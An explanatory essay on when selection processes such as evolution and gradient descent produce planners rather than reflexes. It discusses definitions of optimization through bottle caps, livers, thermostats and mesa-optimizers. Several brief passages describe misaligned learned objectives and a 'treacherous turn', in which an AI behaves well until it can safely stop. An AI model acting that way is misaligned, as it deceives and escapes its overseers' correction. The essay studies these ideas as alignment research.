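# Reflexes and planners as products of natural selection, and what they suggest about training by gradient descent

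## The comparison and the question it raises

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms reproduce become more common over generations. It has produced bacteria, which react to nearby chemicals by fixed rules; digger wasps, which stock their burrows with prey by a routine that looks largely fixed; and people, who can imagine several courses of action and pick the most promising. All of these organisms exist because their ancestors out-reproduced their rivals. Yet bacteria reproduce without planning to, and many people decide not to have children. So we can know that a process selected something for a result without knowing whether the thing pursues that result, or pursues anything at all.

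The puzzle interests people who study artificial intelligence because engineers now make AI systems by a process that resembles natural selection in some ways. A training procedure called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a modern neural network (a large mathematical function loosely modelled on connected nerve cells) until its answers score well, and nobody writes out the rules by which it answers. A network that scores well may be a huge collection of reflexes, or it may also contain something that looks ahead and weighs options. The comparison with evolution has now reached undergraduate teaching. The lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) use human beings as the example of what training might produce.

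### Natural selection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells one of Charles Darwin's examples, about wolves. Wolves with unusually long legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often. They leave more offspring, which inherit the long legs, so long legs spread over many generations. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the process to three conditions: individuals vary, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. An early version of his list required that fitness itself, meaning success in reproduction, pass from parent to child. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that this is stricter than necessary. If tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height brings no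 advantage from then on.

A single step looks like this. Suppose one gene affects leg length and comes in two variants, A for longer legs and a for shorter. Each wolf carries two copies of the gene, and one copy in ten across the population is an A. If the wolves mate at random, a population of 1,000 contains about 10 wolves with two A's, 180 with one and 810 with none. Let their fitness, here the average number of surviving offspring relative to the short-legged wolves, be 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The three groups then contribute to the next generation in the proportions 12, 198 and 810, which add up to 1,020. All of the 12 and half of the 198 carry A, so the new share of A is 111/1,020, or 10.9 per cent. The general formula, which the encyclopedia gives, is

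p′ = (w₂p² + w₁pq) / (w₂p² + 2w₁pq + w₀q²)

where p is the share of A now, q is the share of a, p′ is the share of A in the next generation, and w₂, w₁ and w₀ are the fitnesses of wolves with two, one and no copies of A.

A rise from 10 to 10.9 per cent is small, but if the advantage lasts, A goes from a tenth of all copies to nine tenths in just under fifty generations. If wolves with one copy of each variant do best, however, then under the same formula both variants stay in the population indefinitely. Mutation supplies new variants for later rounds of selection, and Darwin argued that a patch of light-sensitive tissue could become an eye in this way. A variant spreads because it has already helped its carriers reproduce, not because any wolf aims at longer legs or any part of the process looks ahead.

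### Gradient descent

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Training starts with a measure of error, also called a cost or loss, and changes the weights so as to bring the error down. Hanada asks students to imagine hilly ground in total darkness. A position on the ground stands for a setting of the weights, and the height there stands for the error. Someone who wants to find a low point can put down a ball, let it roll a little, stop it, and repeat. In symbols, each weight θ changes by the rule

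new θ = old θ − ε × (slope of the error with respect to θ)

where ε, the learning rate, sets how far the ball rolls each time.

The smallest possible network has one weight and multiplies its input by that weight. Suppose the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, so the ideal weight is 3, and training starts with a weight of 1. The output is 2, which is too low by 4. If the error is half the square of the difference, the error is 8. The slope at this point is −8, so a tiny increase in the weight lowers the error by eight times as much. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves from 1 to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6, and the error falls to 2.88. Another step takes the weight to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3.

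In a large network, the procedure computes such a slope for billions of weights at once, usually from a small random batch of examples, and nudges them all together. It can guarantee only a local low point, because the slope doesn't show whether there is a lower one elsewhere.

Gradient descent may not be selection in the biologist's sense, because it keeps changing a single network, whereas the wolves form a population of rivals. Readers argued over this point under *Optimisation*, a forum post on the difference between selection and prediction. One objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. Another answered that it can count as choosing among all the small steps available from the network's current state. The label "selection process" is useful here in a loose sense, for any process that changes or filters candidates according to how well they do by some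 measure. Its product is whatever it yields, whether an organism or a trained network.

### What a thing is for and what it aims at

Much of the current vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. For example, two chess programs could always play the same moves, but one tries out continuations and scores the positions they lead to, while the other looks up each position in an enormous table of good replies. Only the first is an optimizer, because the definition depends on how a system works and not on its results.

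Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimized to do, which they call its purpose, from what it optimizes for, which they call its goal. Every trained network has a purpose, because training shaped it to score well, but it may have no goal. Their own example of something with a purpose but no goal is a bottle cap. *Optimisation* makes a similar distinction by comparing bacteria that become resistant to an antibiotic with a hacker who gets into a secure system. Both get past a defence, but only the hacker predicts what will work. The bacteria became resistant because those that happened to resist the drug survived and multiplied.

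When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer, "mesa" being their opposite of "meta". Programmers specify the base objective, which training uses to choose between networks. The network chooses between its own options using a mesa-objective, which is whatever training happened to find that worked, not something anyone specified. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the network itself, which runs a search, and not to a separate agent inside it.

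The idea predates the term "mesa-optimization". Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, probably written in 2016 according to LessWrong's *mesa optimization* page, described human beings as optimizers that natural selection had produced by accident. Hubinger and colleagues dropped the word "daemon" because it came from discussions of humans and evolution and so made people think of something human.

The paper admits that its definition is hard to apply. There is no general and precise account of what counts as an optimizer, and researchers can see only part of what goes on inside a network, so it is hard to establish whether a given network is one. It is also unclear whether search is what matters. The paper assumes that a system which searches will pursue a coherent objective, but concedes that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the behaviour it warns about. Still, defining optimizers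 by their results would be worse for this purpose, because almost anything that works well would qualify, and the puzzle about bacteria and people would disappear without being solved.

### How the paper uses evolution

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution, which they write selects organisms, to a first approximation, for inclusive genetic fitness. This measure counts the gene copies an organism passes on through its own offspring and other relatives. Most organisms are not trying to achieve anything. Plants, for example, run heuristics, or rules of thumb, that evolution selected beforehand. People run such heuristics too, but some of their behaviour comes from the brain searching for ways to achieve its own goals. This lets people do things that are entirely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers. It also lets them act in ways that lower their genetic fitness,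 as when they decide not to have children. In this analogy, evolution is the base optimizer and human brains are mesa-optimizers.

The paper's qualifier "to a first approximation" is important. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, reports that population geneticists tend to think poorly of the idea that natural selection maximizes fitness, although the view that organisms behave as if maximizing it is still widespread elsewhere in biology. It is also hard to decide how to measure fitness. Godfrey-Smith describes two types of organism whose members all split into two offspring, one type after a day and the other after two days. The types have equal numbers of offspring per individual, but the faster type doubles every day while the slower grows by a factor of about 1.4, so the faster type takes over. Nobody wrote down fitness the way programmers write down the error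 before gradient descent begins to reduce it, so biologists have to work out which quantity predicts what will spread. Evolution therefore fits only loosely the paper's own definition of an optimizer, which includes an explicitly represented objective.

The paper offers the comparison only as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)", and a footnote warns that the real situation is more complicated and that the comparison will not survive close scrutiny. That seems about right. The human case shows that a process without foresight can produce something that has foresight, but it doesn't show how often this happens, and the process was natural selection, not gradient descent.

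How often natural selection itself has produced such an optimizer depends on how strictly the term is defined. According to Arbital, natural selection pushed hard enough to produce one "in one case". *The Road to Wanting*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks why natural selection stumbles on wanting "over and over". The two seem to conflict mostly because they use different standards. Yudkowsky and Soares also find "wantlike" behaviour in amoebas and thermostats, which would not count under the strict definition unless they searched through options.

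The standard for counting an organism as an optimizer also shifts within the 2019 paper. Its main passage on evolution contrasts plants with humans. Some pages later, it contrasts plants with animals that have nervous systems, which it describes as performing their own optimization. But wasps have nervous systems, so if a wasp's routine really is fixed, a nervous system is not enough. The line between heuristics and search would then fall somewhere among animals, and the paper does not try to locate it.

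### Whether it plans and what it wants

People use the evolutionary comparison to argue about two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a selection process will produce an optimizer at all. The second is which objective the optimizer's search will serve if it does. Hubinger and colleagues treat these questions separately, and call the problem of getting the optimizer's objective (the mesa-objective) to match the objective used in training (the base objective) "inner alignment". In their toy example, a system is trained to find the door in mazes where every door is red. If it has learned to seek red things, it will score perfectly until it is put in a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors.

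Most of the attention has gone to the optimizer's goals. Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* observes that human taste buds steered people to sugar and fat when both were scarce, and still do now that ice cream is cheap. Hanada gives students much the same example of sweet food and adds contraception. These examples show clearly that a product's behaviour can diverge from the measure that shaped it, but they are poor evidence that the product plans. An insect with a fixed attraction to sugar would overeat in a sweetshop just as a person does, without any goal-directed search.

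The comparison is disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will not reliably give AI systems the goals their makers intend, since evolution selected people for reproduction and people use condoms anyway. The forum post *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* challenges this argument and, as its title suggests, proposes comparing training to selective breeding instead. Yudkowsky and Soares also urge care with biological comparisons. Their *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), from the same website, argues that even rerunning evolution from around the level of the jellyfish would almost certainly not produce human values again, let alone running gradient descent.

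Writers often give only a sentence or two to whether selection produces an optimizer in the first place. Hanada remarks that a model facing a wide variety of inputs may do better to search for a good answer than to memorize one for every situation. A commenter under *Optimisation* similarly guesses that selection produces a predictive agent when local conditions vary so much that this is the easiest way to cope with them. Hubinger and colleagues go further and build a simple model of the trade-off. The guess is plausible, but it needs testing against bacteria and wasps, which also live in a varied world. This report is about when a selection process produces something that searches and when it produces something that works without searching. It covers the resulting optimizer's goals only where people dispute the comparison itself.

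## The bottle cap, which is optimized but does not optimize

Hubinger and colleagues took their bottle cap example from AI researcher Daniel Filan's short 2018 essay *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which credits it to another researcher, Abram Demski. Filan worried that programmers might unknowingly train what Hubinger and colleagues later called a mesa-optimizer. Ideally, they could detect this by reading the program before running it. That requires a definition of optimization, and Filan argued that one natural definition fails.

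On that definition, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. A cap on a bottle of water therefore optimizes the amount of water in the bottle, because without the cap, or with a loose or leaky one, the water would evaporate or spill. Filan thinks this is the wrong answer, because the cap is just a rigid object, and whoever designed it did the optimizing. This seems right, since the cap considers no alternatives and would sit just as tightly on an empty bottle.

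### Two definitions of this type

Filan had two published definitions in mind. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks the possible outcomes by how much the supposed optimizer would prefer them. He then takes the probability that an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have occurred without the optimizer. The optimization power, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of one divided by that probability. A probability of one in 1,024 gives 10 bits, and one in a million gives about 20.

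Suppose a bottle holds ten water molecules and, without a cap, each is equally likely to end up inside or outside. The chance that all ten stay inside is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so the cap scores 10 bits. A half-litre bottle holds about 1.7 × 10²⁵ molecules, so by the same calculation its cap scores 1.7 × 10²⁵ bits, which is implausibly high for a piece of plastic.

However, the cap fails Yudkowsky's second condition, which is that we should treat something as an optimizer only if no better description makes that unnecessary. There is no point in claiming that a coin wants to come up heads if we can just say that it always comes up heads. Likewise, we can predict everything the cap does from its shape and stiffness. Talk of optimization becomes useful when we can't predict a system's steps but can predict where it will end up, as a beginner can when playing chess against a grandmaster.

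Filan accepted that this condition excludes the cap but was uneasy about it, because a program might search clumsily, in ways that anyone could predict from its code, and surely still be an optimizer. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the condition depends on what the observer knows, and that a powerful enough mind could predict people by modelling their brains as machinery. That mind would no longer need to count people as optimizers, although nothing about people would have changed. This is a serious drawback if we want to know what evolution built.

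The other definition comes from ethics. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, wanted to work out which physical objects have preferences, and what they are, without assuming the answer at the start. One way to study a strange organism would be to put it in different environments and see what it increases. But some things, such as entropy (roughly, disorder), increase almost everywhere, with or without the organism, and these should count for little. Oesterheld captures both thoughts with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

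P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

Here s is the object and u is a possible goal. P(u) is the goal's prior probability, which is higher for simpler goals. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted u would pick this object, and P(s) is the object's overall probability.

Suppose someone picks one of a thousand objects to put on the neck of a bottle, and is equally likely to want to keep the water in, to want to increase entropy, or to have no particular goal. If they want to keep the water in, they pick the cap one time in ten. If they want to increase entropy, any object will do, so they pick the cap one time in a thousand, just as they would with no particular goal. Given that they picked the cap, the probability that they wanted to keep the water in is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.001 + 0.001), or 98 per cent.

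So the formula handles entropy well but the cap badly, because Oesterheld deliberately equates u being the object's goal with u having been the goal of an entity that chose the object. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, this merges a thing's goal with its purpose, and the cap has a purpose but no goal.

### The liver and the bank balance

Yudkowsky's second condition rules out the cap, so Filan added the example of the liver, a complicated organ that is harder to describe mechanically. If Filan's liver were missing or behaved very differently, Filan would be dead or too ill to earn anything, and would have a much lower bank balance. It is also hard to think of anything else the liver could do, given the rest of the body, that would raise the balance much further. By the definition, the liver is therefore optimizing Filan's bank balance. Filan would rather say that it breaks down toxins, makes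 proteins and produces chemicals for digestion, even if that is a less precise account of what it does.

A reader suggested that the definition might pick out things downstream of an optimizer, since bottle caps and livers are both products of real optimizers. Filan replied that this still gives wrong answers. There would be far fewer Holiday Inns if the Earth had no crust, so the crust would count as downstream of something that optimizes the number of Holiday Inns. The liver would count as downstream of an optimizer of Filan's income, although evolution produced livers long before anyone had an income.

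The reader then suggested requiring that the optimizer actually cause the thing, which rules out the hotel example. The reader also thought the definition needed to account for mediation, since the liver affects the bank balance only through health and is therefore better called a health optimizer. This seems sensible for the liver, but Filan pointed out that whether one thing is a subgoal of another is a question about computation, so the fix may rely on the internal workings that the definition was meant to avoid.

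### The Go player

The cap and the liver meet the definition without being optimizers. Six years later, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (Filan, 2024) described an optimizer that does not meet it. The paper's method comes from a thought experiment in moral philosophy named after Harry Frankfurt. In it, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have made her shoot if she had decided not to. Alice still seems responsible, even though she could not have done otherwise.

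In Filan's version, a good Go player imagines the results of various moves and plays the ones most likely to win. The Go master Shin Jinseo stands unnoticed behind the player and will take over if the player vanishes or begins to play very badly. Removing the player would therefore make their side *more* likely to win. By the definition, the player isn't optimizing for a win, although they plainly are.

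One reply questions whether the example works. If the player wanted their side to win by any means, failing to hand over to Shin was a mistake, and if the goal was to win personally, removing the player would defeat it. But anything optimizes something if we can choose its goal afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about the bottle cap, which perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. To avoid this problem, the reply allows only simple goals.

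The reply concedes that mistaken beliefs remain a problem. Suppose a different Alice has spent her life in a room with a button, and people outside have given her every reason to think that pressing it creates beautiful paintings. In fact it destroys them. If we looked only at the effects, we would conclude that her goal is to destroy paintings. To get the right answer, we must consider what she believes, or what someone with her evidence should believe. The Go player also falsely believes that nobody is waiting to take over, so I don't think the reply rescues the original definition.

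### Flint's alternative

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines optimization by how a whole physical system changes over time, rather than by comparing what happens with and without an object. An optimizing system tends to move from any state in a large set, called the basin of attraction, to a much smaller target set, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way.

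Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. It starts with an estimate of 1 and reduces the error (x² − 2)² with a learning rate of 0.001, so the estimate rises slowly towards 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 halfway through, the program brings it back down. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. The basin excludes some numbers the computer can store, although Flint takes it to include them all. From 0 the estimate never moves, from −1 it approaches the negative root, and from 100 each step overshoots further than the last.

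A ball rolling into a valley is also an optimizing system, and so is a growing tree. Billiard balls are not, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. Flint compares optimizing systems in three ways:

- **Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large. A ball in a valley recovers from a push but not from a barrier in its path. Add a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom, and the system can cope with barriers too, though a tiny change to the robot's memory might now wreck it.
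- **Duality** is how far we can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it acts on. With a robot moving a vase, this is easy. A tree has no such division, and it can regrow even after someone cuts through its trunk.
- **Retargetability** is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target. Altering a few memory cells could send the robot's vase somewhere else. No such change will redirect the ball, and giving a tree differently shaped leaves would mean editing the DNA in all its cells.

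The bottle cap fails to qualify as an optimizer even before we consider duality or retargetability. Flint takes the basin to be all the arrangements with the water inside the bottle, and the target set is the same, so the system does not move from a larger set of states to a smaller one. It is also not robust, because if one molecule gets out, the cap does nothing to bring it back.

Flint considers a person trying to make money, together with the surrounding economy, an optimizing system, since the person can overcome many obstacles. But Flint rejects the question of whether the liver is the part that optimizes, comparing it to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Filan replied in the comments under *The ground of optimization* that the liver clearly is an optimizer, since it reliably performs various tasks for the body, though it doesn't optimize income.

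Retargetability suggests a better answer than Flint's. A small change in a person's brain might make them write poetry instead of making money, whereas damage to their liver would only stop them earning. That gives some reason to locate the pursuit of money in the brain, even though the person needs both organs.

### Where to draw the starting set

A researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory objected that Flint's verdict on the cap depends on an arbitrary choice of basin. If a special cap in a sealed room let water molecules into the bottle but not out, every molecule in the room would eventually end up in the bottle. The cap behaves identically whichever basin we choose, but this is an optimizing system if the basin includes molecules anywhere in the room, and it isn't if the basin includes only those already in the bottle, as in Flint's treatment of the ordinary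 cap.

Flint's disturbance test partly answers this, because moving a molecule outside would reveal the difference between the two caps. An ordinary cap fails the test whatever basin we choose. Flint's satellite example is more troublesome. Flint denies that an orbiting satellite is an optimizing system, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push. But air resistance slowly brings many satellites down, so if the target is wreckage on the Earth's surface, the satellite resembles the ball in the valley.

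The sizes of the sets are just as unreliable. Another commenter under *The ground of optimization* noted that we can add irrelevant variables to the description of a system and have them all reset to zero at every step. Adding twenty binary variables makes the basin about a million times larger but leaves the size of the target set unchanged, so the system looks like a far more powerful optimizer. When there are infinitely many states, it is unclear even what "smaller" means. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* gives the example of a square-root program that ends up somewhere in a small interval around the answer. That interval has the same cardinality as the whole positive line.

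These difficulties matter more for borderline cases than for clear ones, and Flint accepts a sliding scale. For the puzzle about reflexes and planners, the bigger limitation is that the definition also covers trees and rolling balls, so we can't use it to identify what people have that bacteria lack. One reviewer observed that Flint had largely redescribed what mathematicians call an attractor, a set of states towards which a system tends, and had left out learning. The reviewer argued that an agent can steer many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

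### Workings or behaviour

The definition also excludes some things that look like optimizers. One commenter described a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position, and which stops caring once anything disturbs the pieces. Its basin and target set are identical, like the cap's, so Flint's definition excludes it too, even though the AI might foresee a draught and plan to shut the window. John Wentworth, another commenter, raised the case of a program that finds the best value of a function by solving an equation in one go, without gradually approaching the answer. Flint replied that such methods are rare in practice and usually depend on step-by-step calculations, but Wentworth pointed out that those steps solve smaller problems, not the original one.

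In the same discussion, the researcher Richard Ngo concluded that we should define optimization by the computation a system performs, not by its outcomes. His first attempt at such a definition was that an agent is an optimizer if it plans towards some goal using abstractions. He conceded that this excludes evolution and probably needs broadening. Hubinger and colleagues' definition also depends on the computation, since it requires an internal search.

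On the podcast AXRP (2021), Filan made the case to Evan Hubinger for focusing on behaviour. Gradient descent mostly selects networks for what they do, and researchers know little about how they do it, so the behaviour that training produces might be easier to predict than the internal workings. Hubinger replied that a network with an internal objective and one with a collection of heuristics can behave identically throughout training and then very differently in new circumstances. Which one training produces depends on its inductive biases, meaning its tendency to favour some networks over others that perform equally well. Hubinger argued that we need to know what an optimizer looks like inside to reason about those biases.

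This is a good reason to care about internal workings, but behaviour can still be evidence about them. If two systems would behave differently in new circumstances, an experimenter can create those circumstances and observe the difference, though the result would not define what is inside. Looking back on the bottle cap essay, Filan still held that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works, but knew of no definition that avoided the counterexamples and let people check from the mechanism alone whether something was an optimizer.

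## The thermostat, which corrects errors without searching

A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature, such as 20 °C, called the set point. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and the difference between that and the set point is the error. The thermostat's action is to switch a heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The heater changes the temperature, the sensor measures it again, and the loop repeats. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the action counteracts the error, and they call a device that works this way a controller.

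A heating system can have a sensor and still lack feedback. Schilt, Meister and Schuetz (2026), in *Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control*, describe a traditional type of heating system that measures only the outdoor temperature. It uses a fixed formula to supply more heat when it is colder outside. If sunshine warms the house, the system keeps heating at the same rate because it does not measure how far the indoor temperature is from the target.

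A thermostat makes no predictions, although its designers may have made some when they chose its rules. *Self-Excitation* (2015), a study of heating in an office building, simulates an ordinary thermostat that waits 15 minutes between switching on and off, since otherwise it would switch rapidly back and forth around the set point. It also starts heating before people arrive. Its designers chose how early by working out how long the heater would need in freezing weather, so it starts just as early on a mild morning. The thermostat is a reflexive system, meaning that it follows rules set in advance and doesn't compare predicted outcomes.

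A room with a working thermostat meets Flint's definition of an optimizing system, since it returns to about 20 °C from many starting temperatures. But the thermostat doesn't search for anything, so it isn't an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues use the word.

### Many tries or one path

Abram Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use "optimization" for two different things, selection and control. A selection process can try many options, score each one and keep the best. Demski's main example is simulated annealing, a computer method that repeatedly builds a candidate, such as a set of weights for a neural network, scores it and tries again. A bad candidate does no harm beyond wasting a little time.

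Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile. The missile flies only one path, so it can't try several routes and keep the best one. Each turn also affects which turns are possible later.

This makes it harder to measure how well a controller performs. We can compare the output of simulated annealing with a random candidate from the same set of options, but to judge the missile, we have to imagine paths it didn't take and decide what an unguided missile would have done. The bottle cap's absurdly high score came from a similar comparison with an imaginary bottle that had no cap.

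Demski tried several ways of making the distinction between selection and control precise. Distinguishing them by which results matter works better than distinguishing them by whether they have perfect information about each option. Only the final result matters in selection, whereas every result along the way matters in control. A gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds therefore faces a control problem, because every pull wins or loses real money, even though it leaves the machines unchanged. Perfect information is a poor test because gradient descent, a selection process, usually estimates the error from a small batch of examples, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller.

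Natural selection is a counterexample to this version. Demski considers it an obvious selection process, yet every generation has to survive and there is no final result. This may be partly because evolution looks different at different scales. Many variants live side by side in a population, as if on trial, but the species as a whole has only one history and can't go back to a variant it has lost.

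### From the bottle cap to the chess program

Demski put five things in order to ask when a powerful controller becomes an agent. A bottle cap has no real sensors and no means of acting, so it does its job very predictably. A thermostat has a sensor, a means of acting and a rule for correcting errors. A plant is like a very complex thermostat. It achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings, but no part of it seems to store a target the way a thermostat stores 20 °C.

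A guided missile can also use a simple model of the world to track its target. Demski thinks it probably steers by formulas and doesn't compare alternative routes, but isn't sure how real missiles work. A chess program is a controller, because it gets one path through each game and every move counts, but before each move it compares many possible continuations, evaluating each one separately. Demski notes that this kind of search is the best way we know of building very powerful controllers.

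Only the chess program is an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. If Demski is right about how the missile works, it has a model of the world, represents an objective within that model, and calculates how to achieve it. It still has no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because it doesn't search. Demski suspects that things become agent-like somewhere before the chess program.

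A system later in this order can lack something an earlier one has. For example, the thermostat has an explicit target, which the plant apparently lacks. Similarly, an organism might have a model of its surroundings without searching for plans, so evidence of a model is not by itself evidence of search.

### Two thermostats

Suppose a room cools by half a degree an hour in ordinary winter weather and warms by half a degree an hour when its 2-kilowatt heater is on. A simple thermostat checks the temperature every hour. It turns the heater on if the room is below 20 °C and off otherwise. If the room starts at 20 °C, the heater stays off for an hour and the temperature falls to 19.5 °C. The heater then comes on for an hour, the room returns to 20 °C, and the cycle repeats.

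A planning thermostat has a model of the room, made up of the same facts about how fast it warms and cools. Every hour, it goes through all eight ways of having the heater on or off over the next three hours, predicts the temperature at the end of each hour, and calculates the cost of each schedule. Fuel costs 10 pence per kilowatt-hour, so an hour of heating costs 20 pence. Discomfort counts as 50 pence for every degree above or below 20 °C at the end of each hour. The planner picks the cheapest schedule or, if two tie, the one that heats later. It follows the schedule for only one hour before measuring the temperature and planning again.

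These are the predictions when the room is at 20 °C:

| Heater in each hour | Predicted temperatures (°C) | Cost at a steady price (pence) | Cost if the price quadruples after one hour (pence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off, off | 19.5, 19, 18.5 | 150 | 150 |
| off, off, on | 19.5, 19, 19.5 | 120 | 180 |
| off, on, off | 19.5, 20, 19.5 | 70 | 130 |
| off, on, on | 19.5, 20, 20.5 | 90 | 210 |
| on, off, off | 20.5, 20, 19.5 | 70 | 70 |
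| on, off, on | 20.5, 20, 20.5 | 90 | 150 |
| on, on, off | 20.5, 21, 20.5 | 140 | 200 |
| on, on, on | 20.5, 21, 21.5 | 210 | 330 |

At a steady price, two schedules tie for cheapest at 70 pence. The planner picks the one that heats later, so it leaves the heater off. An hour later, the room is at 19.5 °C and the two cheapest schedules both start with heating, so the planner turns the heater on. Nobody could tell the planner from the simple thermostat by watching the heater.

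Now suppose the planner receives a forecast that the fuel price will quadruple in an hour. Heating straight away still costs 70 pence in total, but waiting an hour costs 130. The planner turns the heater on at 20 °C, while the simple thermostat leaves it off and has to heat at the higher price. After three hours both rooms are at 19.5 °C, but the planner has spent 20 pence on fuel and the simple thermostat has spent 80.

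The simple thermostat and the planner also differ if someone leaves a window open. Suppose the wind is so strong that an hour of heating makes the room only 0.2 °C warmer, and the extra warmth is gone an hour later. Heating then costs 20 pence and saves only 10 pence of discomfort. If the planner has a window sensor and its model includes this effect, it leaves the heater off until someone shuts the window. The simple thermostat heats the whole time. A planner with no window sensor would do the same, because every hour it would predict that heating would warm the room as usual.

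Engineers call this kind of planning model predictive control, and they use it in real buildings. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran such a controller for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. After allowing for the weather, it used 18.1 per cent less heat pump energy than a constant set point would have (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 30.9 per cent). The planner adjusted the set point of a thermostat, which still ran an ordinary feedback loop.

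*Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) illustrates how looking ahead can help. On one day, the set point jumped by 2 °C at six in the morning, and the house's backup heating elements came on. The predictive controller also let the house cool overnight, but it warmed it gradually in the morning and mostly avoided the backup.

A planner optimizes the formula it is given, which may not capture quite what people want. Schilt and colleagues simulated two controllers that planned twelve hours ahead with a one-equation model of a house. One minimized the square of the heating power, and the other aimed only to keep the house close to the target temperature. Over six days, the first used 603 kilowatt-hours and the second used 590. Squaring heavily penalizes short bursts of high power, and Schilt and colleagues suggest that avoiding these bursts led the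 first controller to use more energy overall.

### Objects or ways of looking at them

Demski ended up doubting that selection and control are different kinds of object, since they may be different ways of analysing the same one. If we ask how well the final output of a selection process does in the real world, we treat the process as a controller with one chance to succeed. If we look inside a controller for beliefs, goals and plans, we treat it more like a selection process. A game-playing program needs both kinds of analysis.

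The planning thermostat can also be judged as a selector or as a controller. It succeeds as a selector if it finds the cheapest schedule according to its model, and as a controller if it keeps the real room comfortable at low cost. If a window is open and the thermostat has no sensor to detect it, the thermostat succeeds as a selector but fails as a controller.

Still, only the planning thermostat generates and compares schedules, however we analyse the two. Demski's doubt is a good reason not to treat "controller" and "optimizer" as mutually exclusive, since a planner can be both. It is a weaker reason to stop asking whether something searches.

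### Whether search is what matters

Hubinger and colleagues expect an optimizer to keep pursuing its objective in unfamiliar circumstances, because it works out its behaviour from that objective. The planning thermostat shows why this is plausible, since it can apply the same rule to the new price when the price changes.

Demski objects that their definition leaves out powerful controllers, including AI systems that could steer effectively towards a bad outcome without searching. Demski thinks such a system would be less likely to plan a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it has a good opportunity not to, but it might still do severe harm.

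Demski argues this more forcefully in a later post, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. A system that doesn't search is as worrying as an equally effective one that does, because the consequences are the same. People worry less about systems that don't search because it is hard to see why a network would memorize good strategies for an objective it was never trained on. Demski replies that a realistic network would compress its strategies into simpler rules, which could work during training but steer the network in the wrong direction in new situations.

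The same post argues that "search" is too vague a term to rely on so heavily. At one extreme, a program tries every possible strategy. Others search more cleverly or use calculus to find the answer directly, and at the other extreme a program looks up the answer in a table. The planning thermostat could try every strategy, or it could look up choices that an engineer had worked out in advance. For 21 temperatures, a window that is open or shut, and two possible prices in each of the next three hours, the table would need 336 entries. If the planner looked twelve hours ahead, it would need 172,032.

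Demski is right that it makes no difference to the householder whether the thermostat searches or uses a table, as long as the table covers everything that happens. But that condition is hard to meet, and it gets harder as the device has to deal with more things. Demski's argument shows that equally effective systems are equally dangerous, but not how often a system that doesn't search will be as effective as one that does.

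In the comments on *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Richard Ngo objected that Demski's broader category seems to include anything competent. Demski proposed excluding "totally myopic" systems, such as one that answers each question well without steering the world in any direction, but wasn't sure how to define them. The broader category may be better for assessing danger. But like a definition of optimizers by their results, it would include bacteria, wasps and people alike, so the narrower category is more useful here.

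### A thermostat's beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett prefers not to draw a sharp line anywhere between thermostats and people. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a way of predicting behaviour that he calls the intentional strategy. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett says that if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour in many situations, the system really has beliefs.

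By this standard, we might credit a thermostat with about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. Dennett objects that this is too generous, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or boilers. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment. At most, it believes that some unspecified thing is too F or too G, and that a certain action will correct this.

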